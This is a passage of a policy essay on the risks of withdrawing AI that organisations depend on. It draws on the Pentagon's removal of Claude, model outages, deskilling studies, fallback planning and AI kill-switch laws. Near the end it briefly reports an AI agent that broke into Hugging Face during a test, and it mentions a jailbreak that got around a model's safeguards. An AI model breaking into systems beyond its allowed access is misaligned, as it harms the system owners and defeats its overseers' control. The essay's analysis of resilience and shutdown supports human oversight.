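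Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become "effectively irreversible", even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, and on anyone who holds back losing out to competitors. Rules that bind all competitors can ease that pressure. The worldwide limit on sulphur in ship fuel did so by making all shipowners buy cleaner fuel at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI companies could become powerful enough to block such rules.

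Irreversibility is the hardest part of Kulveit and colleagues' claim to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself mean permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Showing that the loss would be permanent requires explaining why all of these would fail and could not be rebuilt. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible pressures on each, but do not show that recovery would be impossible.

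## What happened when AI and other automation were withdrawn

Companies, regulators and the US military have withdrawn particular AI and other automated systems, but nobody has yet withdrawn AI from a whole society. In a few cases, researchers measured how people coped. We can judge how demanding these withdrawals were by adapting Parker and Irvine's conditions for a termination shock, which for AI would be heavy reliance, a sudden stop and a long absence. None of the best-documented cases met all three conditions.

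### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Military staff used Claude to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software. The defence contractor Palantir also built it into Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

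The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it, and allowed six months to switch to another provider. Formal notice followed in the first week of March.

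The Pentagon itself feared that its AI software might stop suddenly. Emil Michael, its technology chief, was quoted in Fortune (2026) on realising that the software might fail or refuse a request during a war, with no alternative ready. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

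A phase-out let the military keep using Claude while engineers prepared its replacements. In mid-March the military was still using Anthropic's tools in operations in Iran. The Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Why it took seven months

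A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. Most of the work involved what people had built around Claude.

Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because they relied on prompts and workflows that developers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other developers stood to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. The replacements then needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026).

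Users also had to learn how the new models fail. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, pointed out that experienced users knew which of Claude's answers needed checking. After the switch, when the withdrawal looked finished, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Some Pentagon staff resisted giving up Claude, whereas the plant workers Bainbridge described resisted automation and kept switching the process back to manual. A few tasks returned to older tools, such as searching data by hand in Excel, and one official called the change wasteful. Others were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle.

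That bet had some basis. *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that a court ruled against the ban in late August. But the department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the designation that the appeals court reviewed stayed in force. People have a reason to keep their old workflows usable while a withdrawal might still be reversed, and contractors were openly considering whether to leave Anthropic in a way that would let them return quickly.

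Progress was uneven across the services:

- The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.
- Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, in June, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported.
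- The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, slightly ahead of the department's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", and he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. A Korean account of the BBC's story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, although 5 October was only five weeks after the planned exit at the end of August.

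The whole exit took about 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, longer than the planned 180 but much less than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. The department treated the move as urgent, and OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting. It also helped that, as Kahn described it, the military mostly used Claude as a chatbot on top of existing software. An organisation whose AI agents ran whole processes unsupervised would have had more to rebuild.

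### One supplier fewer, but no less AI

There is little evidence of how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in calling the move a success.

An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of using it there gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, where users can't build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. The twelvefold gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing Claude either.

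The Pentagon kept using AI during the seven months it spent removing Claude, and its reliance on AI may well have grown. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. One official now refuses to look at staff work that has not been through an AI model at least once.

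The Pentagon replaced one AI supplier with three others while it continued to use AI, like a solar geoengineering programme changing its aircraft without stopping the flights. The case is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to change supplier, but little evidence of how the military would manage without AI, apart from the few tasks that went back to Excel.

Having several suppliers protects the department just as backup fleets would protect a cooling programme. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. But this protection has the drawback Parker and Irvine identified for SAI. If several suppliers can do the work, none of them can stop it alone. Anthropic's refusal did not end the uses the company objected to, because the department could look for another supplier that would accept its terms.

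A supplier's refusal can still have some effect. OpenAI first accepted the department's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Pressure on the remaining suppliers achieved part of what one supplier's withdrawal could not.

### Interruptions that ended within weeks

Other withdrawals were more sudden than the Pentagon's but much shorter. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe using records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

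The first analysis, from 2023, covered more than 8,000 users. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also used tools that hide their location more often, so part of the recovery probably came from people getting around the block.

A later version, with more than 36,000 users, found less dramatic effects. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. One explanation is that beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions, while experts knew which tasks to give ChatGPT.

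Since the result changed so much with a larger sample, the early figure of one half is not a reliable estimate of the harm a ban does. The Italian ban was sudden, but people had barely begun to rely on ChatGPT, which was only four months old. Programmers had worked without it the previous autumn, employers had not reorganised around it, and other coding assistants remained available.

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. The directive arrived that afternoon and did not specify the national security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).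 The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The models were therefore unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and few people had access to Mythos 5, so most users could return to whatever they had used the week before. If the same order had come after two years of use, far more work would have depended on the models.

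The shutdown is more informative about speed. One government's order to one company cut off users around the world from a product within hours, though the order didn't require cutting off all of them. Anyone planning for the loss of an AI system can't assume that a formal restriction on some users will leave the service working for the rest.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, after people had used the model for more than a year. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model's behavior, and others missed its warm tone or had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

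In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day by then. For most people, the six extra months had worked as an unplanned phase-out. For the rest, possibly hundreds of thousands of people, a more capable model was not a substitute because it lacked something they valued in GPT-4o.

OpenAI could easily restore GPT-4o because it still had the model and the computers to run it, and nobody had to retrain staff or recover lost knowledge. The service came back before most of the consequences of losing it could develop, like an SAI programme that resumes flights within months.

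### What people could still do themselves

People in all these cases could soon return to the same AI or move to another. A Finnish case involving much older automation is closer to the loss Bainbridge warned about. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting services firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software had worked well, but once it was gone, the accountants found that they no longer fully understood the work it had done for them.

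The firm recovered, so the loss of skill was not permanent. In a longer study of the case in 2023, the researchers explained why nobody had noticed the problem earlier. Staff who trusted the software paid less attention to what it was doing, checked its results less and let their own knowledge lapse. Managers also became complacent, and each of these habits made the others harder to notice.

Recovery was probably easier here than it would be elsewhere. Accounting standards set out the rules for valuing fixed assets, so an accountant who has forgotten them can look them up. The firm also still employed accountants, and its other work continued as usual. One firm's recovery does not show how often such losses become permanent.

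Doctors may also perform worse without AI after they have been using it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. After it was introduced, the doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it.

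The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after:

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean that doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients than before. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the fall can't be attributed to beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

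But the drop in detection might have other causes. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods could have differed. The clinics also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The last row of the table supports this suspicion, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. If AI helps with detection at all, something besides lost skill must have lowered that rate.

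A second limit, more important for the question of withdrawal, is that the doctors never gave AI up but kept switching between examinations with and without it. The study therefore doesn't show whether their detection rate would have recovered after a few weeks of working without AI, as Lambiotte's model would predict, or stayed low.

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads by choosing at random who gets AI. In the GPT-4 study that Park and colleagues cite, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions than students with no AI. When the researchers took the AI away for an exam, the same students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Students with a version designed as a tutor did 127% better in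 practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in a study that Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a library they did not know. Those who had been allowed to use AI averaged 50% on a later quiz without it, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. People who asked the AI to explain its code tended to do better than those who only asked it to write code.

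The participants in both experiments were learning something new, so they failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. That is arguably worse in a long withdrawal, because an accountant who has forgotten a procedure can refresh an old memory, but someone who trained with AI from the start has none. Both tests were short and came soon after the AI-assisted work, so they don't show how quickly the participants would have caught up with a few more weeks of unaided practice.

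### If everyone lost AI at once

Sorted by outcome, most of these cases look mild. But the people involved often recovered thanks to help that would disappear if a whole society lost AI together:

| Case | Outcome | What helped | Available in a general withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Quick recovery | Recent experience of working without it, other tools, ways around the block | Mostly not |
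| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Service restored after 19 days | Very little dependence, other models | No |
| GPT-4o | Restored, then substitution | A newer model | No |
| The Pentagon and Claude | Substitution | Rival suppliers, seven months | Time, perhaps, but no rivals |
| Accounting firm | Recovery after a loss of skill | Trained staff, written rules | In some professions |
| Colonoscopy | Probably poorer performance, duration unknown | Doctors still did the whole examination | Yes |
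| Students and programmers | Less learning, duration unknown | Teachers and colleagues who had learned without AI | Yes, but fewer over time |

No case in the table demonstrates a lasting loss of ability, partly because hardly anyone has looked for one. The Dutch benefits scandal did lasting harm, but through the algorithm's use, not its withdrawal. Frimpong reports that the families' debts indirectly led authorities to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases, and that the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

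The record is also skewed towards easy cases. Organisations are most willing to drop a system when they have something to replace it with, and regulators are most willing to ban one when little depends on it. People avoid the withdrawals that would cause the most damage, so a list of those that happened will tend to understate the danger.

Substitution would change more than any other outcome in a general withdrawal. Suppose that Google, OpenAI and xAI each carried a third of the Pentagon's AI work. If one disappeared, the load on the other two would rise by half. If two disappeared, the load on the last would triple, and it might not have enough computers to cope. If all three disappeared, only people and older software would be left to do the work. All three could be lost together if one rule covered every supplier, if the models shared a serious flaw, or if their data centres lost power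 in the same crisis.

Recovery would also slow down if every hospital, bank and ministry had to rebuild its procedures in the same year, because they would compete for the same specialists. The Pentagon could call on contractors and security reviewers who were not busy with many similar requests. Saunders quoted 12 to 18 months for certifying one new system, but with so many organizations waiting for certification, it could take longer.

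The cases in which people had to rely on themselves are more reassuring. Without AI, experienced Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of patients, and the accounting firm relearned its work. Where trained people remain and still do part of the job, service would probably be slower and worse at first after a withdrawal, then improve. But each study concerned a single task, and the number of trained people had not yet fallen. Once most of the staff have left, as at the insurer in the earlier example, too few people would remain to do the work, even if they had kept their skills.

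## Preparing an AI system for withdrawal, and where the comparison fails

An organisation that wants to be able to withdraw an AI system must prepare while the system is still working, because trained staff are much easier to keep than to replace. States running a large SAI programme would have a similar reason to buy backup aircraft before they needed them. Some lessons from SAI carry over to AI, but differences between the two cases change which preparations would work.

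### SAI and AI compared

| | SAI | AI that does an organisation's work |
|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden during use | Warming from greenhouse gases | Missing staff, lapsed skills, more work than people could handle |
| Does use itself cause it? | Mostly not | Often |
| When harm begins after a sudden stop | Months to years later | Minutes later in a hospital, weeks later in some offices |
| Who can restore service | States with aircraft ready | The supplier, a rival supplier or trained staff |
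| Is a slow exit possible? | Yes, over decades, if greenhouse warming has nearly stopped | Yes, if the system is safe enough to keep using |
| What ends the dependence | Carbon removal, probably for about a century | Hiring, training and new procedures, for months or years |

The buffer period can be far shorter for AI, because a system stops working as soon as someone switches it off. An insurance customer can usually wait a week for a routine payment, but a hospital that relies on AI to set drug doses may have only minutes. A two-month repair would be quick enough to prevent a termination shock in solar geoengineering, but far too late for the hospital's patients.

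Greenhouse gases build up largely independently of SAI, so when a programme stops, the temperature returns to roughly what it would have been without SAI. Using AI, however, can itself reduce people's capacity to work without it, so stopping can leave them worse off than if they had never started. The insurer in the earlier example settled 1,000 claims a day before it had AI and would probably still settle about that many if it had never bought any, but on the day it switches the AI off, it can settle only 100.

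This also gives organisations more control over their dependence on AI. An insurer can keep training people while it uses AI, whereas flying the aircraft differently does not remove greenhouse gases.

The remedies for termination shock, a quick restart or a slow phase-out, also assume that SAI is safe to keep running. Suppose a hospital switches off an AI system because it has started recommending fatal doses. Restarting it would bring the danger back, and phasing it out over a year would keep patients at risk for that year.

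Governments could face the same problem with SAI if they discovered a terrible side effect late in a programme. Parker and Irvine argue that such harm would show up early, but their argument is less reassuring for AI. Aircraft could spray the same material for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A new model can take over important work before anyone has much experience of how it fails.

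Which preparations help therefore depends on why the AI has gone:

| Preparation | One supplier has an outage | One model is dangerous | All suppliers' models share a dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the same model | Works after a repair | Brings the danger back | Brings the danger back |
| Use an older, weaker model | Works if it runs somewhere else | Works if it lacks the fault | Works only if it lacks the fault |
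| Use another supplier | Works if it has spare capacity | Usually works | Fails |
| Have staff work without AI | Works for part of the load | Works for part of the load | Works for part of the load |
| Withdraw in stages | Too late to start | Works if people can tolerate the danger meanwhile | Works if people can tolerate the danger meanwhile |

### Switching to a weaker model

One proposal for dealing with a dangerous model is to switch temporarily to a safe fallback, a weaker but better-understood AI system. A rule based on this proposal would make AI companies and their customers prepare the switch in advance for each important task, much as regulators require hospitals to have backup power.

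Suppose an AI company finds that criminals can use its newest model to get into bank accounts. The company alerts the banks, switches their requests to last year's model, and changes any instructions that work only with the new model. The banks add human checks because last year's model makes more mistakes. The company restores the new model once engineers have fixed the fault.

AI companies can already do some of this preparation. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so customers could return to an older one. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came back in July, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to the older Opus 4.8.

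A fallback model can be useful even if it is much worse than the one it replaces. If the insurer had a weaker model that could settle 2,000 claims a day, switching off the main system would leave 900 a day unsettled instead of 2,900.

The supplier has to maintain the old model, and customers have to keep testing their software with it. Computing power may be less of a problem, because withdrawing the new model frees the machines that ran it. If those machines have failed, the old model has to run on machines elsewhere, which costs much more.

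Falling back on an older model fails if that model has the same fault, which is quite possible when one company built both with similar methods and data. The fallback also becomes less useful as organisations hand over tasks that only the newest models can do. For example, a customer might rely on AI agents to run whole processes unsupervised, when last year's model could only answer questions about the work.

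*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a range of responses to dangers that appear after a model's release, of which a full shutdown is the most drastic. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models and agree with customers beforehand on which restrictions developers may impose. Without such an agreement, a developer that suspects a serious fault may hesitate to act for fear of breaking its contracts.

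### Keeping people in practice

Trained staff are the only fallback that doesn't depend on any AI model, but they are also the most expensive. The insurer would need 300 people in full practice to settle all 3,000 claims by hand, and paying them to stand by would cancel most of its savings from using AI.

The insurer could instead decide which claims can't wait. If one in ten is urgent, such as a claim from a family whose house has burned down, 30 people in full practice could settle all 300 urgent claims a day. It already has 20 people, so it would need ten more and a way to keep all 30 in practice. The other 2,700 claims would wait or go to a weaker model.

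How much practice people need is uncertain, but the equations in Lambiotte's model give a rough idea. If somebody works without AI for a share p of the time, their skill averages

skill = p / (p + r · (1 − p))

where r is the speed of forgetting divided by the speed of relearning. When the two speeds are equal, one day a week without AI maintains only 20% of full skill. If people relearn four times as fast as they forget, it maintains 50%. Both figures are probably too low for experts who check the AI's work carefully, since the model gives them no credit for that.

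By the same formula, with equal speeds, a company with 100 employees has an average skill of 20% whether everyone works without AI one day a week or 20 people never use it. But the second arrangement leaves 20 full experts, who could handle urgent cases and train the others. For the insurer, this suggests permanently giving the urgent claims to 30 people who work by hand. They would do useful work every day, but each claim would cost more than if the AI handled it.

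Like backup aircraft, the 30 people would be an easy target for budget cuts. Ambitious employees may also avoid a job in which they can't use AI. And the estimate of what is urgent may hold for only a short time, since claims that can wait a week will become urgent within six months.

### Rehearsing an outage

An organisation can test its fallback by temporarily switching off the AI. The consultancy PwC's *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* recommends a "well-rehearsed plan B", including tests of what happens when something the organisation depends on fails. PwC sells such advice, but the recommendation is sensible because an untested plan can rely on people who have left or passwords that no longer work.

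The insurer could start rehearsing by switching off the AI for a day for one team that handles a tenth of its claims. About 290 claims would be unsettled at the end of that day. If the company can normally settle 300 more claims a day than it receives, it would catch up the next day. Switching it off for every team would leave 2,900 claims unsettled, and recovery would take about ten days. After the small rehearsal, managers can count the errors as well as the backlog, fix what went wrong and try a longer outage.

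Withdrawal is easier to test with an AI system than with SAI. Grounding the aircraft for a month would test whether crews could restart the flights, but the temperature would hardly change. A pause long enough to reveal the effect on temperature would cause some of the warming that SAI was meant to prevent. The main effects of a planned AI outage appear within hours or days, and the organisation can end it at any time. Regular outages also give staff practice in working without the system.

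Short drills can be misleading, however. For a day, people can work late, postpone difficult cases and get help from colleagues who still have AI, but they couldn't do this for three months in a general withdrawal. A drill at one company also doesn't show whether its bank, repair firms and telephone provider depend on the same model, because their AI is still running. In a hospital, even a short drill could hurt patients unless extra staff are present, so some tests would have to use simulated cases.

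### Several suppliers and one fault

The June shutdown prompted many organisations to plan for losing a model. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, suggested that a company relying on one model might mix the newest models with older and open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. It could also run some on its own machines. Joanna Chen, the security chief of the password company Dashlane, advised designing systems so that engineers can swap one model for another.

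Each extra supplier needs its own contract, security review and tests. The Pentagon found that installing a different model can take minutes, but rebuilding the work around it takes months. A second supplier is therefore a fallback only if the organisation has done that rebuilding in advance.

A second supplier is worth most if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If some failures hit every supplier at once, the share of time in which all n suppliers are down is about

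c + iⁿ

where c is the share of time lost to common causes and i the share each supplier loses to causes of its own. The table compares unrelated failures with a case in which a tenth of the lost time has a common cause (c = 0.1%, i = 0.9%):

| Number of suppliers | Hours without AI, unrelated failures | Hours without AI, one tenth from common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 a year | 88 a year |
| 2 | 0.9 a year | 9.5 a year |
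| 3 | 0.01 a year | 8.8 a year |

When failures have common causes, a third supplier saves less than an hour a year, and a hundred suppliers would save little more. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody knows the true share. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes. Two suppliers that seem separate may also resell the same model.

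The June order may be an example of a fault that several suppliers share. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbroken model had done, and that no supplier can currently make its safeguards perfect. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a government that treated all suppliers equally would have removed the alternatives as well as the original model.

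Running an open-weight model on one's own machines avoids some common causes of losing access, such as a government order to a supplier or a failure at its data centre. It also makes a dangerous model harder to withdraw. NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, points out that almost all AI systems now run in outside data centres, where somebody can disconnect the user. Shutting down a model remotely on a customer's own equipment requires access that the customer may have blocked.

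### Limiting reliance and leaving in stages

Parker and Irvine discuss keeping SAI small enough that it could stop overnight without serious harm. A regulator could similarly limit the shortfall that hospitals, banks and power companies would face if they suddenly lost AI. This limit is more flexible than one on AI use, because an organisation with a better fallback could use more AI.

Suppose a regulator allows the insurer a shortfall of 300 claims a day. If the main model stops, 30 people in full practice can settle 300 claims a day and a weaker model can settle 2,000, so the insurer may take on 2,600. With the people alone, it may take on only 600. The higher limit applies only if the regulator believes the weaker model would survive whatever stopped the main one. If the weaker model failed too, an insurer with 2,600 claims a day would have a shortfall of 2,300.

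The insurer currently settles 3,000 claims, so under either limit it would lose customers to rivals unless the rule covered the whole industry. Everyone would also pay more for insurance. The limit would face the same pressure as a ceiling on SAI. Inspectors could also easily miss indirect reliance, such as when a hospital orders its medicines without AI but its distributor can't deliver them without it.

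An organisation that already relies too heavily on AI can withdraw in stages, reducing the system's share of the work as it hires and trains people. Lambiotte describes lost skill as an obstacle to leaving AI that grows the longer people have used it. Withdrawal is therefore easier if it starts early.

The insurer needs 280 more people to replace its AI completely, which would take seven years if it can train 40 a year. Suppose it is withdrawing the AI because the AI wrongly rejects 30 claims a day, and that this number falls evenly to zero as people take over the work. Over seven years of 250 working days, the AI would wrongly reject about 26,000 more claims. That might be acceptable if customers can appeal and get their money, but it would not be acceptable if the errors killed people, even if a sudden stop were very disruptive.

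A weaker model can make a slow exit possible even when the main one is dangerous. The insurer could switch to the weaker model at once, accept a backlog, and then replace it with people over several years. An SAI programme whose particles turned out to be harmful could likewise switch to different particles and then phase those out. In both cases the substitute has to be ready beforehand.

Staged withdrawal can also stall, as the Pentagon's did in places. An organisation can reduce this risk by ending the AI's access to one task at a time on fixed dates, if staff believe the dates will be kept.

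### What the law requires

Laws and bills on withdrawing AI mostly require developers to be able to halt a system, and contain much less about who does the system's work afterwards.

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, was an early attempt to address both AI shutdown and its risks. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down promptly, and to consider the risk that doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

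The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would revive the idea. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Read strictly, the revenue threshold could exempt a new model in its first year on sale, although the Department of Homeland Security could change the definition.

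Companies would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, such as unintended behavior that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, the department could order them to do so. Ignoring the order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill accounts for the possibility that people depend on the system. When the department writes its rules, it must consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the system down to shutting it off. One measure provides a safe fallback by moving dependent operations "to a backup system or an earlier version". The department must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it only has to consider these things, so it could write rules that require no backup.

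Protection is weaker in an emergency. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but that part of the bill doesn't require the department to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would do. Once companies receive an order, they must notify users as far as practicable, but there is no minimum notice period. They must also preserve the model's files so that it could be restarted.

A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time. A hospital that depends on the system has no right of appeal under the bill, and a week would be too long for it to wait.

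Critics say the bill would create the kind of danger it is supposed to prevent. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the shutdown mechanism to a US government encryption chip from 1993. The chip had a built-in way for officials to read messages, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The article argues that a kill switch would similarly give attackers a way to disable AI in banks, power grids and water systems, and that foreign governments would hesitate to buy American AI that Washington could turn off.

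Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a related argument in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They want regulators to focus on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead of a kill switch.

The comparison with the chip is only partly convincing. Companies that run models in data centres can already cut users off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so the bill would add few new shutdown mechanisms. It would also let officials order a company to act without giving them a switch of their own. An attacker might still hijack the company's shutdown procedure or forge an order, so the procedure should be secured. The critics are right that shutting down AI in essential services could do great harm, but that is as much a reason to add a firm duty to keep a fallback as it is to reject the bill.

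They also object that the bill ignores incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

The government would still have power to halt AI if the bill were rejected. In June it used export controls, which were not designed for the purpose. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The bill would at least require officials to consult other departments and report to Congress. But Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier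 write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Other shutdown bills have also stalled. In September a Republican senator tried to fast-track one, but a single objection from another Republican stopped it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation. AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, according to Giella's *What Trump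 has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the insurer's supplier only withdrew its system in this sense, the insurer could keep using it, but a recall would leave the insurer with 2,900 unsettled claims a day.

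Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. The people overseeing a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state", but this requirement concerns the system more than the organisation using it. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them. Its definitions have applied since February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

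The EU's rules for finance do more to protect the organisations that depend on AI. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have tested exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. An AI model rented over the internet would normally count as such a service. Firms must also assess the danger of relying on too few suppliers. But an exit plan may consist of moving to another provider, so an insurer could comply and still be unable to cope with a fault in every provider's models.
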